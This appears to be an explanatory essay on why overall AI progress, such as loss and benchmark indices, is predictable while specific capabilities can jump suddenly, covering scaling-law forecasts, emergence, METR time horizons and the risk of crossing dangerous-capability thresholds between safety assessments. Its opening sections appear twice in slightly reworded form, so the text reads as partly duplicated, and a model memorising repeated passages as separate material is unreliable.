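# Predictable Overall Progress and Surprising Gains in Specific AI Capabilities

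## What does it mean for AI progress to be predictable overall and surprising in particular?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous collections of text and then answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. Researchers track overall progress by a model's average error or its combined score on many tests. They also test single skills, such as adding two three-digit numbers or finding a flaw in a piece of software. The overall measures have improved fairly steadily for years, but models have gone from almost no ability to competence at some single skills within one or two generations.

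OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both predictable overall progress and a surprising gain in a specific capability. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The surprise came on a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds known beforehand, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had tended to do worse on this test as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

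### The basic terms

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers feed it text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training compute, the usual measure of scale, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 operations.

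Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) defines it in the standard way, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. With base-2 logarithms, a model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 on that token, and a probability of one sixteenth gives a loss of 4. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or some other score, as a function of compute, data or model size.

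Few people care about loss for its own sake. They care what a model can do, and for that they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. With four options per question, guessing earns 25% and nobody can score above 100%, so a plot of scores against scale or general ability often takes the form of a sigmoid: an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom, rises steeply and flattens again near the top. Leaving aside the marks for guessing, the simplest version is

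score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the scale or ability of the model, m is the midpoint, at which the curve is halfway up, and k sets how steep the middle is. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* fits a sigmoid to MMLU scores against loss, while allowing that abrupt discontinuities may describe some other capabilities better.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the initial text-prediction stage. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It usually uses much less compute than the first stage but can substantially change what the model can do.

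A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes setting a threshold as deciding the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and makes a threat more likely. It advises evaluators to do this when they design the test, before there are results to dispute.

### A tiny slice of a smooth whole

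*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, is the standard statement of the contrast. It makes two claims about overall progress. Loss on a broad body of text falls predictably as developers scale up model size, data and compute in the right proportions. Lower loss also tends to go with better results on many tasks, though only on average and rather loosely. Neither claim guarantees anything about a given task. Ganguli and colleagues say so in a footnote, and add that the tasks people usually measure may not be the only ones that matter.

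They explain that any specific task is "a tiny slice of a model's output probability distribution", so it can change fast while the distribution as a whole changes smoothly. As an invented example, suppose that the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000 of the test text, and that a new model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 (hopeless) to 0 (perfect). The average loss over the whole text falls by 0.00005. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* cites losses of 5.16 for a version of GPT-2 and 4.36 for its successor GPT-3, a gap of 0.80. Learning arithmetic outright would account for one part in 16,000 of a gap like that, too little to notice on the loss curve. In practice, GPT-3 improved about as sharply with size at three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

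Ganguli and colleagues compare AI progress to weather. Daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages because a single data point can vary much more than a broad average. The comparison shows how overall progress can be predictable while specific capabilities are surprising, but I would not use it for more than that. A warm day in January can be followed by a cold one, whereas models that have learned to add mostly keep that ability. The comparison also doesn't explain why one skill improves suddenly while another improves gradually, and Ganguli and colleagues admit that they don't know when or why this happens.

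## What does it mean for AI progress to be predictable overall and surprising in particular?

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text to answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. Researchers track their overall progress by average error or combined score on many tests, and these measures have improved fairly steadily for years. Researchers also test individual skills, such as adding two three-digit numbers or finding a flaw in a piece of software. Models have gone from almost no ability to competence in some individual skills within one or two generations.

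OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains examples of both patterns. The company accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also cited a test called Hindsight Neglect as an example of capabilities that "remain hard to predict". In this test, models must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds known beforehand, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had tended to do worse as they grew larger, and extrapolating from them would have predicted a worse score for GPT-4, but it reversed the trend.

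### The basic terms

A language model has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers feed it text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training compute, the usual measure of scale, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 operations.

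Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the standard definition, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a test text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a token is 1 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4 if the model gave it one sixteenth. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or some other score, as a function of compute, data or model size.

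Few people care about loss for its own sake. They care what a model can do, and for that they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Guessing earns about 25% and nobody can score above 100%, so a plot of scores against scale or general ability often takes the form of a sigmoid: an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom, rises steeply and flattens again near the top. Leaving aside the marks for guessing, the simplest version is

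score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the scale or ability of the model, m is the midpoint, at which the curve is halfway up, and k sets how steep the middle is. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* fits a sigmoid to MMLU scores against loss, while allowing that abrupt discontinuities may describe some other capabilities better.

Post-training is the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It can substantially change what a model can do, often at a small fraction of the cost of the initial stage.

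A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that setting a threshold means deciding at what level a capability becomes dangerous and makes a threat more likely. It advises evaluators to decide this when they design the test, before they have results.

### A tiny slice of a smooth whole

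*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, contains the best-known statement of this contrast. It claims that loss on a broad body of text falls predictably as developers scale up model size, data and compute in the right proportions. It also claims that lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks, though only on average and rather loosely. The paper notes in a footnote that neither claim guarantees anything about a given task, and that the tasks people usually measure need not be the only ones that matter.

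They explain that any specific task is "a tiny slice of a model's output probability distribution", so it can change fast while the distribution as a whole changes smoothly. As a made-up example, suppose that the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000 of the test text, and that a new model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0, meaning it predicts them perfectly. The average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.00005. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* cites losses of 5.16 for a version of GPT-2 and 4.36 for its successor GPT-3, a gap of 0.80. Mastering sums would account for one part in 16,000 of a gap of that size, too little to notice on the loss curve. GPT-3's addition did improve sharply with model size. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit sums right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

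Ganguli and colleagues compare overall AI progress to seasonal averages and specific capabilities to daily weather. Daily weather is less predictable because a single data point can vary much more than a broad average. The comparison shows little more than how predictable overall progress can coexist with surprising gains in specific capabilities. A warm day can be followed by a cold one, whereas larger models mostly keep the skills that smaller ones acquired. The comparison also doesn't explain why one skill improves suddenly while another improves gradually, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when or why this happens.

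The claim about the commercial effect is better supported. Spending more on a model is less risky when a developer can estimate how much the larger budget will improve general performance, so companies build larger models quickly. But the developer still cannot list in advance what the new model will be able to do.

### Steep, unforecast, off-trend

People who call a gain surprising may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

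A gain is steep if the score rises a lot over a small increase in scale or a short time. A steep gain is abrupt if it runs from near failure to substantial success. A gain is unforecast if nobody predicted it or the predictions were wrong, so whether a gain is unforecast depends as much on the forecasters and their methods as on the model. A gain is off-trend if the result is above a baseline, and whoever makes the claim has to specify whether that baseline is the past trend in that domain or the level that the model's general ability would imply.

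A model's score on a long task can rise steeply while its error per step follows a steady trend. Suppose a twenty-step calculation counts as right only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability q, given that the earlier ones were right, completes the calculation with probability q^20. (*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general rule, q^r for r steps.) If four successive models halve their error per step, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, their scores on the whole calculation are about 1%, 12%, 36% and 60%. One more percentage point of reliability per step would add a third of a point to the first model's score and nearly 14 points to the fourth's. Yet anyone who had measured the error per step in the first three models could have forecast the fourth model's 60% by extending the trend.

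A gradual gain can also go unpredicted. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of increasing size short descriptions of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend, a use of language models they oppose. Accuracy rose with size, without a sudden leap, reaching 63% for a model with 52 billion parameters, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. There was no sign that the models did better at this task than their general ability would suggest. The surprise was that they could do the task at all, since nobody had built them for it. Ganguli and colleagues use the case to argue that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until someone gives a model the right input.

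A gain can be off-trend without being steep or unforecast. For example, a developer might train a general model further on radiological images, adding them in small batches and checking the score along the way. The model would end up reading scans better than its general ability implies, but its score would rise gradually, and a pilot run could have shown roughly where it would end.

Much of the literature combines these claims under the word "emergent". In an influential 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and added that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition ignores the mechanisms inside the network and gives the false impression that only sudden, unpredictable abilities are emergent.

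The part about prediction is an empirical claim, and it looks too strong as a general rule. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work in which emergent abilities were harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting, in experimental training runs, when one internal mechanism would abruptly appear, with a median lead of 975 training steps. The mechanism lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This result falls far short of forecasting a dangerous skill in a frontier model, and researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden capability gains are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

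### Scale and calendar time

Whether a gain looks steep also depends on the horizontal axis. Some charts plot performance against scale, usually training compute, and others plot it against time.

Suppose a skill improves by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase normally takes about seventeen months. If one developer makes that increase in a single release, the new model will fit the trend when skill is plotted against compute, but when skill is plotted against time, it will show a sudden jump equal to about seventeen months of normal progress.

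The reverse happens too. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it scored higher on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. This is unsurprising if scores are plotted against release date, but it breaks the trend if they are plotted against training compute. Better algorithms, post-training and extra computation while the model is answering can all raise a score without a larger training run. Changing the wording of a request can too. General-purpose models improved sharply at adding large numbers, with no increase in scale, once users prompted them to work step by step.

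Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its planning on the assumption that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. AI systems may come to do much of the research themselves, which would sharply increase research effort. Capabilities could then leap within months while still growing smoothly relative to the effort put in, and that smoothness would be little help to an assessor working to a calendar.

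Gaps between data points on either axis can be misleading. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a smooth curve can look like a jump when the data come from only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute.

### What can happen between two assessments

Developers test models for dangerous skills at intervals, so a model that improves quickly can cross a threshold between two tests before anyone notices.

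In the twenty-step calculation, suppose the dangerous-capability threshold is 50%, a warning alarm is set at 40%, and each of the four models is tested once. The third model scores 36%, which does not set off the alarm. The fourth scores 60%, passing the alarm and the threshold at the same time. A developer who had tracked the error per step would have known this was coming and could have prepared safeguards, so the steep rise does harm only when the developer has not forecast it.

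Google DeepMind's safety framework relies on an "alert threshold" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework 10% for its provisions on how often to test, partly because the framework mentions a safety buffer without saying how large it is or what determines its size. The paper also criticizes the promise to test again when a model shows meaningful new capabilities, because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the safeguards can handle.

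*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins, but considers sudden gains tolerable if they are not too large, frequent or general. It finds some reassurance in the fact that models rarely leap from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling, and in its view that the main risks involve complex plans, which need reliable performance. That reasoning seems weaker when a user can try many times and easily check each result. Someone looking for software flaws, for example, can tolerate a model that fails nineteen times out of twenty.

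Capabilities can also improve between assessments without a new model. Outsiders may discover a better way to prompt a released model or connect it to tools, using only ordinary access. Users would then have capabilities that no safety test had covered, even though the model's training compute and loss had not changed.

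## How well can a model's loss and coding scores be predicted before it is trained?

Developers can find good settings for a small model by training it many times. That would cost too much with a model the size of GPT-4, so OpenAI used small models to develop training methods that would behave the same way at larger scales. These methods also allowed the company to predict GPT-4's loss on a body of computer code and its success rate on a set of programming problems before training finished. Both predictions were accurate, but the second excluded the hardest problems.

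### Forecasting the loss

OpenAI used this formula for the loss:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's final loss and C is its training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because earlier text never fully determines what comes next. The other term is the loss that more compute can remove. The constant a scales this term, and b, which is negative, sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

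OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It found the values of a, b and c that best matched the smaller models' losses, then put GPT-4's compute into the formula to predict its loss. It made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results.

An example with invented numbers shows why c matters. If GPT-4's compute is 1, a = 0.3, b = −0.1 and c = 1, then a model with a millionth of the compute has a loss of 2.19, one with a ten-thousandth has 1.75, and the full model has 1.30. A plain power law without c, drawn through the two small models, would forecast 1.12 for the full model, which is much too low. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports the same mistake with Pythia, a public family of models. Without c, the formula underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter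 model by 0.50, measured with natural logarithms. Including c cut the forecasting error on one held-out text from 22% to 6%, and from 22% to 10% for a second version of the models.

But c also has to be estimated from small runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explains that this adds uncertainty, and that an error in the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends. A change in the training data or method can also alter the curve, so that the small runs predict the large one poorly.

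OpenAI measured loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. A model can score well on text it has already seen by memorizing it. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes, quotes a 2025 OpenAI talk about a later model. In the talk, one OpenAI speaker warned that a change that only helps a model memorize can seem to make it smarter, and said the internal codebase was still the company's best held-out text.

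Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 forecast because OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, data or compute, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

Some of the clearest public forecasts since then come from Marin, an open project that trains language models and publishes its methods. Its Delphi models were trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a 2026 description of one of these models, the team publicly registered a forecast of the largest model's loss. The forecast used one three-hundredth of that model's compute and was within 0.2% of the result. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a second forecast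 for a different design, in which only 16 billion of the model's 129 billion parameters are active at a time. The team registered a loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. These are good results, but the largest commercial runs use about a thousand times as much compute.

### Forecasting a coding score

A loss on computer code doesn't tell anyone how often a model will write a working program. OpenAI therefore made a separate forecast for HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write Python functions. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. The formula was

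−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E means the average over a set of problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. It falls to zero if the model solves every problem on every attempt. The formula has the same shape as the one for loss, without the constant c.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained with one thousandth of the full model's compute has a typical pass rate of 10%, and that k is 0.2. The negative natural logarithm of 0.10 is 2.30. Multiplying compute by 1,000 multiplies this figure by 1,000^(−0.2), or about 0.25, giving 0.58. The full model should therefore have a typical pass rate of e^(−0.58), or about 56%.

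"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms and can differ from the ordinary average. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, both averages are 50%. If it always solves one and solves the other a quarter of the time, the geometric mean is still 50%, but the ordinary average is 62.5%. So even a perfect forecast of the mean log pass rate would not have determined GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

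OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. OpenAI plotted results only for the third-easiest bucket, where its prediction was very accurate. It wrote that its predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

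The Hindsight Neglect test came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Smaller models had measurable scores on the test, and GPT-4 reversed their downward trend. Neither of OpenAI's formulas could have predicted this reversal, however well OpenAI fitted them, because each can only rise or only fall as compute grows.

### Problems that small models never solve

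OpenAI left out the hardest problems because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to measure. It kept a problem only if every model in the fit solved it at least once, given a large number of attempts. One reason for this rule is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a model never solved would make that model's average log pass rate meaningless.

Problems on which a model scores zero can also differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a small model solves one problem once in 10,000 attempts and another once in 10 million. In a test with 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly fail both every time. If both problems followed the curve in the example above, a model with 1,000 times the compute would solve the first on about 10% of attempts and the second on less than 2%. An evaluator who sees only the two zeros can't tell which problem the larger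 model is more likely to solve, or whether it will ever solve either.

OpenAI's method can forecast improvement on tasks that small models already do occasionally, but it will usually exclude problems that require an ability that seems to appear suddenly. This seriously limits its usefulness to anyone worried about new abilities.

One way around this is to make the problems easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of the solution, such as a worked answer with some of the words masked. They tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without help, models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored close to zero. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. The researchers could then fit one formula relating scores to both compute and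 the amount of help, and use it to predict a larger model's score without help.

Their best forecast used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. It came within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

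However, the method requires either a correct solution to each problem or a stronger model that can help, and the best forecast used a stronger model that was given the solution. These are easy to supply for school maths, but doing so may be impossible for a task that no person or model has yet completed. The formula also assumes that a given amount of help is always equivalent to the same increase in scale, which van Adrichem and colleagues found more reasonable for some models and methods than others.

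### From loss to accuracy in two steps

Another approach is to measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which can rise steadily while the model is still choosing the wrong one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this approach to forecast Llama 3's performance.

Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations. It fitted a line relating their compute to their loss on a benchmark's correct answers, often called task loss, and a sigmoid relating task loss to accuracy. To forecast the large model's accuracy, it estimated the model's task loss from the line and converted that to accuracy with the sigmoid. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models. Its score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was only slightly higher than the forecast.

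For the second step, Meta fitted the sigmoid partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models. This let Meta see how accuracy behaved at lower task losses. The method is sensible when earlier models are already fairly good at a task, but there would be no such models for a completely new skill. The method also assumes that task loss and accuracy are related in the same way in both generations, even though Llama 2 had different training data and split text into tokens differently.

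Marin uses a similar two-step method to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, with a sigmoid fitted to results from other developers' models. In its description of Delphi, Marin reports that accuracy stays near chance for models trained with less than about 10^21 operations, even though the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two steps are worse than one because errors in the first carry over into the second. They go straight from compute to accuracy:

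−log(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy on the whole benchmark, adjusted for guessing where necessary, and A and α are constants. This formula closely resembles OpenAI's HumanEval formula, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms for each problem, so it still works when a few problems are unsolved.

The researchers, who worked at Apple, tested the formula on 12 benchmarks. The forecasts were off by an average of 2 percentage points, with errors of 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K. But the models being forecast used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the models used to fit the formula, a far smaller extrapolation than OpenAI or Meta attempted. The researchers also excluded results less than 5 points above chance, so the formula still needs data from models that have begun to succeed at a benchmark.

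A formula that fits existing results well can still forecast badly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the early part of a training run to predict scores after about 18 times as many steps. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, a curve based on general loss matched the early results closely but overshot the final score by about 9 percentage points. The paper attributes this error to general loss containing no information about the particular task. Measures based on expert solutions to each task cut the average error from about 6 points to 2.4.

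General loss is a better guide to capabilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats capabilities as depending only on pretraining loss in that case. But developers often change their data between model generations, partly to improve particular skills, so two models with the same loss may have different abilities.

### How far ahead the forecasts hold

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how well pass-rate forecasts extend to models trained with more compute. They tried to predict the results of the Pythia model trained with the most compute, using models trained with less. They repeated this with different compute limits on the models they predicted from. They tested the models on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

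They scored models by pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Their formula was

−log(pass-at-k) = E + B / C^α

where C is compute and E, B and α all depend on the number of attempts. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute became reliable when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target, meaning that it had at least a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it needed about a thirtieth.

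Even then, the error for 1 or 100 attempts was about 10% of the negative log pass rate. If the true pass rate were 37%, an error of that size would put the forecast at about 33% or 41%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the forecast could fall on the wrong side of a 35% threshold.

The number of attempts also changes the trend. With a single attempt per problem, E is about 2 on GSM8K, so the pass rate would level off at around 14% no matter how much compute the developer added. E is almost zero with 100 attempts, and the plateau disappears. The plateau is specific to one family of models and the way their developers trained them, since GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, though its training data included some of the benchmark's training problems.

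Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting pass rates from the probability a model gives a reference solution. On GSM8K, the constants in their formula hardly changed even when they used models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. They call this a robust signal for long-range forecasts, but the evidence is weaker than that. The forecasts were no more accurate overall than forecasts based on compute, and on MATH one of the constants was stable over only about two orders of magnitude.

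OpenAI's HumanEval forecast reached further, across three orders of magnitude. It left out the hardest problems and grouped the others by difficulty, choices that Schaeffer and colleagues suggest may improve predictions. OpenAI had also designed its training methods to scale predictably, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues relied on public models, including partly trained versions. Two orders of magnitude is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but it comes from one model family and two maths benchmarks, and a different developer might do better or worse.

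### What post-training changes

All of these forecasts concern the first stage of training, which in 2023 largely determined a model's exam results. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after the reinforcement learning that followed.

Developers now rely much more on post-training, the training that follows a model's initial stage. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI prioritized post-training for GPT-5 because it offered better returns on extra compute. A forecast based only on the initial stage would have missed that source of improvement. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which models with similar training compute performed very differently because of post-training.

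Pretraining loss can still help predict how well the finished model will perform. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which models with lower pretraining loss consistently did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The correlation was weaker before reinforcement learning, then ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and grew stronger with more of it. But a developer can use this relationship only after deciding how much reinforcement learning to do, and it may change with a new method or new training tasks.

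Researchers have also begun fitting scaling laws to reinforcement learning itself, whose effect on single domains is a subject for a later section. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the level where it flattens out, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the formula to results on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a good fit doesn't show that it can predict other skills.

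The final level is also hard to estimate from early results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve usually starts to flatten only late in training, at more compute than most researchers can afford. The paper compares the sigmoid with a simpler formula in which performance rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the results almost perfectly, but in maths their forecasts were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute used for the fit. The forecasts varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. By comparison, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance covered a thousandfold increase in compute.

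## How steady are capability indices and task horizons over time?

A forecast of loss or coding scores applies to one developer's next training run. To follow the whole field over several years, researchers need a measure that can compare GPT-4 with models released long after it. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, publishes time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both measures have grown at a fairly constant rate for a year or two at a time, but that growth has also sped up. Some of the smoothness comes from how researchers choose and plot the data.

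### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark has a short useful life. If it is hard, every early model scores zero, and if it is easy, every recent model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that each score follows a sigmoid:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

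C_m is the ability of model m, α_b is the slope of benchmark b's curve, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, which sets the curve's midpoint. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, models go from failing most to passing most over a narrow range of ability, so the curve is steep.

None of these abilities, difficulties or slopes is known beforehand, so a program starts with rough guesses and adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

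Models that took several tests reduce the effect of the gaps, because they let us compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, model B scores 50% on the harder one, and neither has taken the other's test. Model C has taken both and scores 88% on the easier and 12% on the harder. By the formula, C is 10 points above the difficulty of the easier benchmark and 10 points below that of the harder one, so the benchmarks, and therefore models A and B, are 20 points apart.

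The fit determines only the distances between models, so the scores are arbitrary, but a gain of 10 points is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes every other score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Because Epoch fits everything together, new data can slightly change the scores of old models.

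The formula doesn't use release dates or training compute. If the scores form a straight line when Epoch plots them against time, that line isn't built into the formula, which is the best reason to think the steadiness is real. However, replacing the sigmoid with a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which might bend the line.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Their formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They also think the formula overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly every model is still on the flat bottom of the sigmoid.

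### How METR measures a time horizon

METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, instead of inferring it from the models' scores. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. It runs each model on each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

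For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, another name for the sigmoid, to success against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is the slope, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This is the ECI formula with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty.

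On METR's original tasks, the slope β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be just over half a minute. METR reports the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks to estimate and could be distorted by a few faulty tasks.

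A two-hour horizon describes how hard tasks are, measured by how long they take people. Models usually finish them several times faster. A model with this horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who already knows the project could do.

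### The trends

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the ECI scores of models that set a record on release, using data from 1 September 2026. Scores for models without special training in reasoning rose 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, record scores have risen 14 points a year.

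All 13 record-setting models are within 2.2 points of the second line, which is about two months of progress at the line's rate. The individual scores are less certain than this close fit suggests. For example, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

GPT-6 Astra provided a small test of the trend because OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, after Epoch had collected its data. The trend line, extended to that date, gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so the forecast was off by only about a point. The comparison is slightly inexact because refitting changes the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had 161.1 in the earlier data and 162 in Lee's.

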